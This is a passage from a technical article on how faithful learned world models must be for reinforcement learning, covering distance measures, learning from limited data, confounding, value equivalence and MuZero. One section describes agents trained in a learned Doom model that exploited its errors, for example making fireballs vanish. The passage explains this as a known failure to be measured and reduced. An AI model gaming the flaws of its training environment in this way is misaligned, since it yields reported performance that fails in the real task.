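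A model can be very good and still have a distance of 1 from the real environment over endless runs. Suppose the coin box's reports are correct with probability 0.9 and the model's with probability 0.89. The model's probabilities for the next look are never off by more than 0.016, but the long-run frequencies differ, so the distance is 1. Even with a record of 10,000 looks, an observer can identify which of the two produced it only about 95 per cent of the time.

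An error can also stay bounded over many steps. If the real coin starts heads up with probability 0.5, the model's coin does so with probability 0.6, and the two otherwise behave identically, the distance never exceeds 0.1. Lengthening the run doesn't increase it beyond that, because a single record can't show how likely the coin was to start the way it did.

Distances between 0 and 1 are much harder to compute. Chen and Kiefer give two small models whose distance is irrational (√2/4, about 0.354), even though every probability in them is a simple fraction. Kiefer later proved that no program can decide, for every pair of models and every threshold, whether the distance exceeds the threshold.

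Kiefer's proof starts from a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter, changes its state at random, and finally accepts or rejects the word. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts at least one word with a probability above one half. Kiefer builds two models from the automaton. Both generate a random word with the same probabilities and then add a final symbol. Model A adds a plus or a blank with equal probability. Model B adds a plus with the probability that the automaton accepts the word, and a minus otherwise.

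Model B is more likely than model A to output a given word followed by a plus only if the automaton accepts that word with a probability above one half. If there is no such word, the distance equals a number that a program can calculate. If there is one, the distance is larger. A program that could always decide whether a distance exceeds a threshold could therefore decide whether such a word exists, which is the unsolvable problem about automata. Kiefer leaves open whether a program could decide if the distance is *at least* the threshold.

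A program can still calculate the distance to any number of decimal places. This doesn't settle the threshold question, because if the distance is exactly 0.3, no finite number of decimals can rule out that it is slightly above 0.3. High precision also takes a lot of computation. Kiefer proves that approximating the distance to any requested number of digits is #P-hard, even if all runs have a limited length. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A fast way to approximate the distance to any requested precision would give a fast way to solve every problem in #P, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

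Estimating the distance between two models to modest precision is feasible if the runs have a limited length. Kiefer's method draws runs from each model and calculates the probability of each run under both. It then counts how often a run is more probable under the model that did not produce it. The more often this happens, the closer the models are. The method needs about 88,000 runs from each model to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Each further decimal place of precision multiplies that number by 100.

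World models allow more than one action, so a full comparison must also search for the policy under which the model and the real environment differ most. In general, this is at least as hard as the comparison with a single action, which is a special case. Kiefer's sampling method also requires the probability of every run under both the model and the environment. A developer can calculate these probabilities for the model but can only observe outcomes from the real environment.

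## Learning a model from limited experience

A developer who can't look up the environment's probabilities has to estimate them from records of actions and outcomes. More records usually make the estimates more precise. But some probabilities stay unknown no matter how many records there are, and others are estimated incorrectly.

### Actions that nobody took

Suppose that everyone who has used the coin box flipped the coin after every look. Half of their looks returned "heads", and no report helped them predict the next one. The memoryless model, which gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 at every look, fits these records as well as the true two-state model does. Both models give every such record the same probability, so no number of such records can distinguish them. But if an agent looks twice without flipping the coin in between, the second report matches the first with probability 0.82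 in the real box and 0.5 in the memoryless model.

A learner can keep both models and weigh them against each other. A *Bayesian mixture* starts from a list of candidate environments and gives each a positive weight, so that the weights sum to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. After every outcome, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

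The real box and the memoryless model each start with a weight of 0.5. If the agent looks twice between flips, each matching pair of reports multiplies the odds in favour of the real box by 0.82/0.5 = 1.64, and each mismatched pair multiplies them by 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. Matches are much more common, so the odds typically reach 100 to 1 after about 21 pairs. If the agent always flips between looks, no outcome changes the odds. The weights stay at 0.5, and the mixture still gives a probability of 0.66 to a match between two looks without a flip between them.

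In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike proves that such a mixture learns to predict the results of what the agent actually does. If the true environment is on the list, which may be countably infinite, the value that the mixture predicts for any policy converges to the true value with probability one as the agent follows that policy.

The mixture's bad predictions must eventually stop because the mixture is a weighted sum that includes the true environment. If the true environment's starting weight is w, the mixture gives every sequence of outcomes at least w times its true probability. Repeated bad predictions would push the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true probability towards zero, but that ratio can't fall below w. By a standard calculation, if w = 1/1,000, the mixture's prediction for the next outcome is off by a total variation distance of 0.1 or more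 at no more than about 345 steps on average, however long the agent continues.

The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. Leike points out that the agent need not learn the value of "counterfactual actions that it does not take", and this can make a mistake permanent. For example, the "bet" action pays 1 for a report of "heads" and −2 for "tails". After one "heads", the undecided mixture gives another "heads" a probability of 0.66, so it values the bet at 0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 2 = −0.02. An agent that cares only about its next reward turns the bet down and flips the coin. It gets the same value of −0.02 every time it sees "heads" after that. The true value is 0.46, but the agent never learns this, even though everything it predicts about its own behaviour is correct.

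A more patient agent would take a second look, since looking carries no penalty. Patience doesn't always help, though. Leike shows that an unlucky choice of starting weights can make a Bayesian agent behave very badly, and some environments don't allow a second try. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a reward at every step and the other to nothing, without knowing which is which. No policy does well in both possible arrangements. Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the policy that is best for the mixture reaches the highest possible long-run average reward in every candidate environment, provided that some policy can do so, which is not the case with the two doors.

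An agent can also explore just to learn. Leike describes information-seeking agents, which ignore reward and choose the actions they expect to reveal the most about which candidate is true. These agents do learn about actions outside any one policy. In the coin box, a second look provides about 0.08 bits about which model is right, and a look straight after a flip provides none.

The agent needs to seek information, not just surprise. Suppose the box had a button that showed the result of tossing a separate fair coin. An agent that always chose the action with the least predictable outcome would prefer the button (1 bit of uncertainty) to a second look (0.92 bits), and would keep pressing it without learning anything.

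Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives a condition under which experience with one policy is enough to learn about another. From some point on, the agent must give every action at least c times the probability that the other policy would give it, for some fixed c above zero. Predictions for the other policy over any fixed number of steps then also converge to the truth. This holds even for the worst of the most heavily weighted models that together make up, say, 95 per cent of the total weight. An agent that chooses between "look" and "flip" by tossing a fair coin meets the condition for every policy, with c = ½.

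Their own agent is more cautious about actions it knows little about. It plans for the worst case among the heavily weighted models, so in the coin box it would value the bet at −0.5, as the memoryless model does, and decline. Because it rarely tries anything new, it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. A mentor who occasionally looked twice would supply the missing evidence.

### Models of the environment, the agent and the two together

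Records from a single agent have another effect, which is to make the environment look simpler than it is. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three things that a model can predict:

- An *environment model* predicts outcomes for any sequence of actions.
- An *agent model* predicts actions for any sequence of outcomes.
- A *joint model* takes no input and predicts the sequences of actions and outcomes that one agent and its environment produce together.

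A neural network that learns to continue recordings of play, actions included, is learning a joint model.

The three can differ greatly in size, as the earlier example of a controller that resets a hidden bit and then holds it once or twice shows. The controller holds a second time only if the reading after the first hold is "heads" (to use the language of coins). If readings are correct with probability 0.9, only five situations ever arise:

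| Readings since the reset | Next action | Probability that the next reading is "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| None that still matter | Reset | 0.50 |
| Heads | Hold | 0.82 |
| Tails | Hold | 0.18 |
| Heads, heads | Hold | 0.89 |
| Tails, heads | Hold | 0.50 |

These are the five predictive states of the joint model. The agent model has three, because the controller is always about to reset, hold for the first time, or hold for the second time. The environment model has infinitely many, like the coin box's environment model.

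Baltieri and colleagues call an environment model *support-restricted* if it covers only the actions that the controller might take at that point. After any other action, the model returns a failure symbol forever. In the example, it has six states, one for each of the table's five rows and one for failure.

The joint model provably determines the restricted model. Each ordinary state of the restricted model corresponds to one joint state or to several merged ones, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. Someone with unlimited records of the controller could therefore work out the restricted model exactly. Those records don't determine what a third hold would return, because every environment that matches the first two holds fits the records equally well.

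A neural network has no failure symbol unless its designers add one. If it has learned from this controller and then receives a third "hold", it will return a reading that looks like any other. Baltieri and colleagues suggest that researchers who study the internal states of trained networks should ask which of these models the states belong to.

### Evidence at the end of a long sequence

Choosing actions at random will eventually cover everything. How long this takes depends on how well hidden the evidence is.

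Suppose a door has a keypad with ten digits, and every press returns a beep. One eight-digit code opens the door on the eighth press, and the keypad clears after any other eight digits. A second door looks the same, but its keypad never opens it. The two doors behave identically except at the end of the one correct sequence. An agent that presses digits at random at the first door enters the code once in 10⁸ attempts on average, and after 10⁸ attempts it still has a 37 per cent chance of never having opened the door. Trying the codes in order takes 50 million attempts on average, or more than a year and a half at one attempt per second. Each digit added to the code makes the search ten times as long.

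Until the agent finds the code, its records are exactly what the dummy would have produced. A model without the code would be wrong about one random attempt in 100 million, but about every attempt by somebody who knows the code.

The search is this long because the keypad gives no sign of whether the digits so far are correct. If a green light came on after every correct digit, the agent could find the code one digit at a time, in at most 80 attempts. More generally, the number of runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy in a partially observable environment grows exponentially with the length of a run in the worst case. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to 2016 work by Krishnamurthy and others. Learning a faithful model takes at least as many runs as finding such a policy, because a developer who had the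 model could compute an optimal policy without further contact with the environment.

Liu and colleagues then rule out such cases by requiring the environment to be *weakly revealing*, which means that its observations always carry some information about its hidden state. A number α (alpha) measures how much. Roughly, if two beliefs about the hidden state differ by some amount, the probabilities of the observations must differ by at least α times that amount. α is 0.8 for a look at the coin box and 0 for the silent keypad. If one person thinks the coin shows heads with probability 0.9 and another thinks 0.6, they should expect a report of "heads" with probabilities 0.82 and 0.58. Their beliefs differ by 0.3 and their predictions by 0.24, which is 0.8 times as much.

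When there are more hidden states than possible observations, a single observation isn't enough to tell them all apart. The condition then applies to observations from several steps taken together.

Even a small α greatly reduces the number of attempts the agent needs. Suppose the keypad has a faulty light that comes on with probability 0.51 if all the digits so far are correct and 0.49 if they aren't, so α is 0.02. Checking one candidate digit with a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake takes about 24,000 attempts. With ten candidates for each of eight places, the agent needs about 1.9 million attempts, a fiftieth of the original 100 million. For a twelve-digit code it needs 2.9 million, compared with a trillion without the light.

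The algorithm that Liu and colleagues analyse keeps every model that explains the records almost as well as the best one does. It then picks the one with the highest achievable return and follows that model's optimal policy. If the policy does as well as the model predicted, the search has succeeded; otherwise, the new records are evidence against that model. In weakly revealing environments, the number of runs needed grows only polynomially with the length of a run, the numbers of states, actions and observations, and 1/α.

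*Optimistic MLE* (2022) adapts the method to learning a model without any reward. In each round, the algorithm runs the policy on which two of the remaining models differ most in total variation distance. At the end, it returns any model that is left. If our two models of the coin box are the only candidates, the distance between them is 0 under the earlier users' habit of flipping after every look and 0.32 under looking twice, so the algorithm would choose repeated looks. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) presents another algorithm that explores without rewards. The data it collects is enough to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward that a developer chooses later. This is useful for a world model because its developer often doesn't know in advance which tasks agents will practise in it.

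Even with these results, learning can still take a lot of data and computation. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) constructs combination locks that do reveal their hidden state, but through observations that are as hard to tell apart as the condition allows. A learner still has to identify the right action at every step from this weak evidence. The algorithms also take far too much computation for large problems. Liu and colleagues note that just finding the best policy in a partially observable environment is PSPACE-complete, even when all the probabilities are known. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no fast method is known. The theory therefore explains how much data a learner needs, but it doesn't provide a program that could train a large video model.

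Developers avoid much of the search by recording people who already know what to do. One recording of somebody entering the correct code can replace 100 million random attempts. But these people often know something that the recording leaves out.

### Actions chosen for hidden reasons

Suppose a delivery company records how fast its vans take a steep bend and whether they skid. The road is icy on 20 per cent of trips. The drivers can see the ice, but the company doesn't record it. They take the bend fast on 90 per cent of dry trips and 10 per cent of icy ones. A fast van has a 1 per cent chance of skidding on a dry road and a 50 per cent chance on ice. A slow van never skids on a dry road and has a 5 per cent chance of skidding on ice.

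Out of 1,000 trips, 740 are fast. Of these, 720 are on a dry road and 20 on ice, and they lead to about 7 and 10 skids respectively. The other 260 trips are slow, 80 of them dry and 180 icy, and lead to 9 skids. The log therefore makes slow driving look more dangerous than fast driving:

| Speed | Skids in the log | Skids if an agent that can't see ice always chooses this speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.3% | 10.8% |
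| Slow | 3.5% | 1.0% |

A world model should reproduce the last column for such an agent. A model fitted to the log gives the middle column instead, and an agent trained in it would learn to drive fast. A longer log doesn't help, because the estimate for fast driving gets closer to 2.3 per cent.

This is *confounding*, in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, as it did when the technician could see the coin through a window. The company can correct for it by recording when the road is icy, estimating the skids separately for dry and icy roads, and weighting the two estimates by how common each condition is. It could also choose the speed by coin toss on some trips, though this would cause some skids. Once an agent that can't see ice is driving, its own records are safe to learn from, because its choice of speed no longer depends on the state of the road.

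### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A model can also go wrong after learning to predict an expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls these errors delusions and explains them with a small game. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens that box. A sequence model learns from many recordings of the game, which include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

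The model is a flawless predictor of the expert. It gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts the prize with certainty. When the model plays in the expert's place, it picks a box at random, say the left one. In all the recordings, the prize was in the left box whenever the expert chose it, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is ½.

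The same thing happens with the vans. If a model of drivers and roads picks "fast" itself and then updates as if a driver had chosen it, its probability of a dry road rises from 0.80 to 0.97, even though choosing to drive fast doesn't affect whether the road is icy.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ (theta) stand for the hidden situation, such as the location of the prize. If a learner treats an action a as evidence, it updates its probability of θ after seeing outcome y according to

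P(θ | a, y) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(y | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If it treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), the middle factor drops out:

P(θ | do(a), y) ∝ P(θ) × P(y | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose a in situation θ. It gives information about θ only when the expert chose the action. Without this factor, picking the left box doesn't change the model's beliefs about where the prize is, so it predicts the prize with probability ½. The outcome still counts as evidence, so the model learns where the prize is when the box opens.

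The correction requires knowing what causes what, which the recordings alone can't show. They would look the same if somebody filled the boxes after the choice and always put the prize in the chosen one, and in that case certainty would be justified.

Reinforcement learning normally avoids delusions by treating actions as inputs, as in Pr(y | h, a), and never assigning them probabilities. Ortega and colleagues note that this gives the correct update. However, it doesn't fix probabilities that were already wrong. A world model fitted to the expert's recordings, with the choice of box as its input, would still predict a prize in whichever box the agent opened. P(y | θ, a) is right in those recordings, but a learner that never sees θ can only average over it, and the expert's choices distort the average.

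Over a longer interaction, the corrected method draws a possible situation at random according to its current probability, does what the expert would do in that situation, then learns from the outcome. This technique, called Thompson sampling, converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. Delusions also matter less when the observations are rich enough to identify the situation. For example, a van with a sensor that detects ice does not need to infer the state of the road from its own speed.

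### Training on paired runs

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) test a way to train latent-state models directly on the effects of actions. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action, which in most of their experiments is to do nothing. Both runs use the same starting state and random numbers, so any difference between them is due to the action. The model learns to predict that difference as well as the outcomes themselves. A control model trains on both runs as ordinary examples without comparing them, so any advantage over the control comes from the comparison and not from the extra data.

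In one experiment, they trained an existing model further on 10,000 such pairs from a simulated block-pushing task. Its error in predicting an action's effect was 28.4 per cent lower than the control's when measured in the model's internal representation. The advantage was less consistent when measured by the block's actual movement. The error was lower on pairs like those in training, but on new pairs with a more natural mix of actions, it was 3 per cent higher in the cases where the block moved. When they trained on natural action sequences instead, the physical error fell by 13.5 per cent.

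A second set of experiments used a robot finger and included a misleading visual cue, which was correlated with the outcome in training and reversed in some of the tests. The test that reversed the cue alone is the closest to the problem with the vans, and in it the paired model's error in predicting effects was only 3.9 per cent lower than the control's. The error was about 20 per cent lower when the mass and friction of the block changed, whether or not the cue was also reversed. Training from scratch on the comparison also made the ordinary predictions of outcomes more than 50 per cent worse. When Resani and Shi added the comparison late, to a model that had already learned to predict outcomes, those predictions did not get worse, and the error in predicting effects under changed physics was 13 per cent lower than the control's.

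The method requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A developer can often do this with software by restoring a snapshot of the computer, but nobody can return a van on ice to exactly the same physical state. Resani and Shi note that pairs of real trials share neither the exact state nor the noise, so the differences between them would be noisy and possibly biased.

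## How wrong a model can be and still lead to good decisions

A model learned from limited experience will have some wrong probabilities, but many of them never change a decision. Suppose a program can send a parcel by van or by train. The van always arrives in the evening, which is worth 4 to the recipient. The train may arrive in the morning (worth 10), in the afternoon (worth 5) or the next day (worth 0). Two models of the train are wrong in different ways:

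| | Morning | Afternoon | Next day | Expected value of train | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real train | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5.0 | Train |
| Crude model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | Train |
| Close model | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 3.5 | Van |

The crude model leads to the right choice even though its total variation distance from the real train is 0.6, while the close model, at a distance of only 0.15, leads to the wrong one.

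Ordinary training would still select the close model. Most methods look for the model that assigns the highest probability, or likelihood, to the recorded outcomes. The crude model assigns zero probability to any record with a morning arrival, so it gets the worst possible score.

### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. Developers train a model for likelihood and then use it to earn reward, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. The paper compares 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward when likelihood was measured on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from the whole range of possible situations.

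Lambert and colleagues also took one good model of the cart and searched for small changes that would make its controller fail. They altered only the last layer of the network, about 1 per cent of its parameters, and penalised any drop in likelihood. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, but the likelihood rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at the likelihood would have thought the model had improved.

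Their first remedy was to give training examples less weight the further they were from an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good path beforehand. Performance also fell when the training data stayed too close to that path, because the controller sometimes strayed from it and the model couldn't predict what would happen there. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many remedies that followed.

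### Value equivalence

One of these remedies changes what a model has to get right. A planner often calculates a policy's value by repeated correction. It starts with a guess, v, at the value of every history. It then replaces each guess with

expected next reward + γ × expected v after the next step

where the policy chooses the action. This step is a *Bellman update*, and repeating it brings the guesses ever closer to the policy's true values. The planner uses the model's probabilities only to calculate these expectations.

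In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call a model *value equivalent* to the environment if it gives the same Bellman update as the environment for every policy in one chosen set and every function v in another. As with the simulation lemma, the history can serve as the state.

The crude model of the train is value equivalent for a recipient who values the three arrival times at 10, 5 and 0. A second recipient needs the parcel by noon, so a morning arrival is worth 10 and anything later is worth nothing. The train is worth 3 to this recipient, but the crude model values it at 0, the same as the van. The close model values the train at 1.5, which this time leads to the right choice. Only the true probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give the right value for both recipients, so a model that has to serve both must use them.

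Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and if a model has to cover all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies. Few policies are needed to reach that point. In an environment with four actions, four policies are enough: one that always takes the first action, one that always takes the second, and so on.

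The number of functions also matters. A model with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 free probabilities. Each independent function added to the set lowers Grimm and colleagues' upper limit on the remaining degrees of freedom by 400 if the policies cover all four actions, but by only 100 if there is a single policy. With a single policy, adding functions gives no information about actions the policy never takes.

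The set of functions must also be large enough for planning, because each Bellman update produces a new function that the planner uses in the next update. If the set contains every function these updates can produce, planning in the model gives exactly the same result as planning in the real environment.

Grimm and colleagues used both methods to train models of limited size on the same data, collected by an agent that acted at random. On small navigation and catching tasks, value-equivalent training led to better policies than maximum likelihood in every comparison. Its advantage was greatest when the models were smallest, because a small model can't represent everything and so the choice of what it learns to represent matters more.

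### What MuZero's model learned

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system with a model of this kind. Its latent state is a list of numbers that doesn't have to reproduce the board or screen. For each action, the model predicts a reward and the next list. From each list, the program also estimates the situation's value and a *policy prior*, its guess at which actions are worth searching. In training, it runs the model along a few steps of a recorded game and compares the predictions with the actual rewards and the results of its own searches. MuZero reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games.

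Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero does so well because its training covers many policies and many functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that a simplified version of MuZero's training error limits how wrong the model's values can be.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether the model's values are accurate. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. For the policy that had collected the training data, the model's values were almost exact one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for its own agent's behaviour.

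The model's errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the same agent's later, better policies. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will do better.

He and colleagues then ran a search in the model without the policy prior, and removed the network that normally estimates values at the end of each line of search, so the result depended on the model alone. This search failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout, and on the pole it did much worse than the same search in the real environment. With the policy prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone on the pole and the spacecraft, but not on Breakout.

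The prior is usually meant to save time by directing the search to promising actions. He et al. found that it also keeps the search on familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. They studied only MuZero, on three fairly simple tasks, so other value-equivalent models may generalise better. But MuZero's success is weaker evidence for its model than it appears, because the prior protects it from many of the model's errors.

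### Two errors that determine the loss

How much reward can an agent lose by trusting a model? Let B be the policy with the highest value in the real environment, and C the policy with the highest value in the model. Write V for real values and V_M for the model's. The agent uses C, so its loss is

V(B) − V(C) = [V(B) − V_M(B)] + [V_M(B) − V_M(C)] + [V_M(C) − V(C)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because C has the highest value in the model. So the loss is at most the model's underestimate of B plus its overestimate of C. The close model of the train underestimates the train by 1.5 and is right about the van, so the loss can be at most 1.5, and it is actually 1.

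The model's values for all other policies can be very wrong, as long as none of them looks better than C. This is the strongest argument for requiring less than a faithful model. For a single choice, the decision margin leaves similar room for error.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, express the same two terms through probabilities. Their bound on the loss depends on the model's average one-step error along the runs of B and of C. If the developer doesn't yet know the reward, B and C could be almost any policies. Rigter and colleagues therefore control the model's average error under the policy that makes it largest, and collect more data in the environments where they estimate the model is worst.

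### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

But the agent picked C because the model predicts a high value for it, so C is not a typical policy. As with the 100 levers, that value may come from an error.

Suppose the real values of the candidate policies follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors are independent of these values and follow the same curve, so the model is right on average. An agent picks the policy with the highest value in the model:

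| Policies compared | Average value in the model | Average real value | Best real value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The chosen policy is on average only half as good as the model predicts, even though the model has no bias towards optimism. A longer search still helps in this example, because the real value of the chosen policy rises along with the predicted value.

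The result is worse if a few errors are very large. Suppose one policy in 1,000 has a value of 10 in the model but fails in the real environment. A search through 10 policies has a 1 per cent chance of including such a policy. The chance rises to 63 per cent for 1,000 policies and more than 99.9 per cent for 10,000. The agent will nearly always choose the flawed policy once the search finds it, so a more thorough search does more harm than good. Training a neural network inside a model amounts to a very long search.

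### An agent that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give an early example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a model on recordings of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

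A setting called the temperature controls how random the model's outcomes are. At each temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber compared the agent's average score in the model and in the game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, the trained agent was almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random in the game. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw agents move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all, or that made fireballs disappear as they began to form.

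The agent also had an unusual advantage, because it received the model's internal memory as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A policy that receives only outcomes, as in the definition of faithfulness, would have less information, but it could still learn which actions make fireballs vanish.

Raising the temperature made such tricks unreliable. At 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, because the model had become harder than the game. The model was also a less accurate copy, so Ha and Schmidhuber gave up some accuracy to get a better policy. At 1.30, the agent's score in the real game fell again. They could identify the best temperature only from scores in the real game, which a developer may not have in a more dangerous environment.

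In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the "exploitability gap" as a policy's predicted value minus its real value, after the policy has been optimised against the model. In Doom, the gap was 1,893 steps at a temperature of 0.10 and −174 steps at 1.15. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty works on world models for robot control and related uses, and essentially none reported this gap.

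### Penalties and adversaries

Making the agent avoid actions whose results the model may predict poorly is a more targeted remedy than adding randomness. MOPO, a 2020 method that *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the defences, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. If five models predict an average return of 6 for one action, with a difference of 4 between them, and an average of 5 for another, with a difference of only 0.5, subtracting the differences gives scores of 2 and 4.5, so the agent chooses the second action.

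Suppose the penalties are always at least as large as the model's errors. Every policy's penalised value is then at most its real value, so the model can no longer overestimate C. The agent's loss is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy, B, would receive. The agent will do well if the data covers B's behaviour, even if the model is very inaccurate elsewhere.

That condition is hard to guarantee, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Models fitted to the delivery company's log, for example, would all underestimate the danger of fast driving. Their predictions would hardly differ, so the penalty would be close to zero. Like Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent, a penalised agent rarely tries the unfamiliar actions that might improve its model.

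The adversary of Dann and colleagues instead searches for the model's mistakes. They prove that this search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward at each step is the model's error at that step, as measured by a second function called a critic. Researchers can therefore use the same reinforcement learning method that would have exploited the model to find its errors first, and can correct them with new data from those places.

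In a controlled two-dimensional test, policies trained only in the corrected model did nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible policy. No one has yet shown that the method works on anything as large as a video model. It also needs real data from the places where the adversary finds errors, and for a car or a robot arm these may be places the developer wanted to avoid.

### A drone with the wrong weight

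Large errors can also matter more than typical ones when no agent has trained inside the model. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, simulated a small drone that had to reach a goal, in most scenes past obstacles. At each replanning step, the controller used a learned model to compare 512 possible flight plans for the next second. The model received the drone's mass and thrust as inputs, and Min and colleagues deliberately made these inputs wrong without changing the drone:

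| Mass and thrust given to the model | Median prediction error after one second | Successful flights out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.2 cm | 69 |
| Mass 10% too high, thrust 10% too low | 61.0 cm | 8 |
| Mass 10% too low, thrust 10% too high | 74.7 cm | 17 |

The condition with the lower median error had the lower success rate. It also had fewer successes on average across three separately trained models, 8 compared with 18. The median ignores how large the worst errors are, and at the upper end of the error distribution, the condition with fewer successes had the larger errors. Min and colleagues measured all these errors on flights controlled by a different model, so the figures may not reflect the situations the drone met under its own plans.

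In a further comparison, four models with correct inputs each succeeded in 68 or 69 scenes out of 100, although their median errors ranged from 2.6 to 32.8 centimetres. This is weak evidence that accuracy hardly matters, because few of the scenes could separate the models. Across eight versions of the system, including these four, 63 scenes always ended in success and 23 always in failure, so only 14 could show a difference. The least accurate model also took longer to reach the goal, with a median of 4.25 seconds compared with 2.75 to 3.20 seconds for the others.

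Min and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by training the model with randomly wrong values of mass and thrust. The number of successful flights with the overestimated mass rose from 8 to 65, while about one fewer flight in 100 succeeded with correct inputs. The model trained this way relied less on the stated mass and more on how the drone had recently moved. These results come from one simulated drone and one type of planner.

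### Fidelity for a declared use

Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy can only be judged for a declared use. They want developers to state a "decision contract" naming the policies, value functions and outcomes the model is supposed to get right. The crude model of the train would meet a contract for the first recipient but fail one for the second. A contract also has to specify a horizon, because MuZero's values were nearly exact over one or two steps but not over ten.

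The proposal makes claims about models testable, fits the mathematics of value equivalence, and allows for claims of different strengths. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can assign the right value to the best policy and the wrong value to every other. Such a model is enough to estimate what the best policy can earn, but it gives little guidance if conditions change and another policy becomes best.

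The set of policies is the hardest part of the contract to write. It has to include every policy that training in the model could reach. The policies that produced the data are not enough, even though the model's errors on them are easy to measure, because an agent that trains in the model will leave that set, and the model's errors influence which policies it moves to. For a strong learning method, the required set may be nearly every policy the agent can represent, so the developer can't dismiss an error just because it occurs only after histories that are rare in the data.

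If the reward is fixed, a contract that covers all policies is still weaker than faithfulness, because the model can leave out details that don't affect the reward, such as the static on the television. Declaring a use safely saves the effort of modelling those details.

Even this saving depends on the reward including everything that matters. Wang and colleagues warn that a model sufficient for its task may omit facts needed for safety. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward only for the dust it collects. A model that leaves out a vase on the floor can still give every policy the correct value, including policies that knock the vase over. If the owner later adds a penalty for breakages, the model can't calculate it, and the developer has to collect new data about vases. An owner who cares about breakages therefore has to name them in the contract before training starts, even if the reward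 doesn't yet depend on them.

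## What an agent's competence reveals about its model

A faithful model gives every policy its correct value, so an agent that plans perfectly with it makes optimal decisions. An agent can also make good decisions with a bad model. The crude model of the train led to the right choice even though all its probabilities were wrong. But doing well at many different goals requires a more accurate model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the goals are varied and long enough, an observer can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

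### What the theorem assumes

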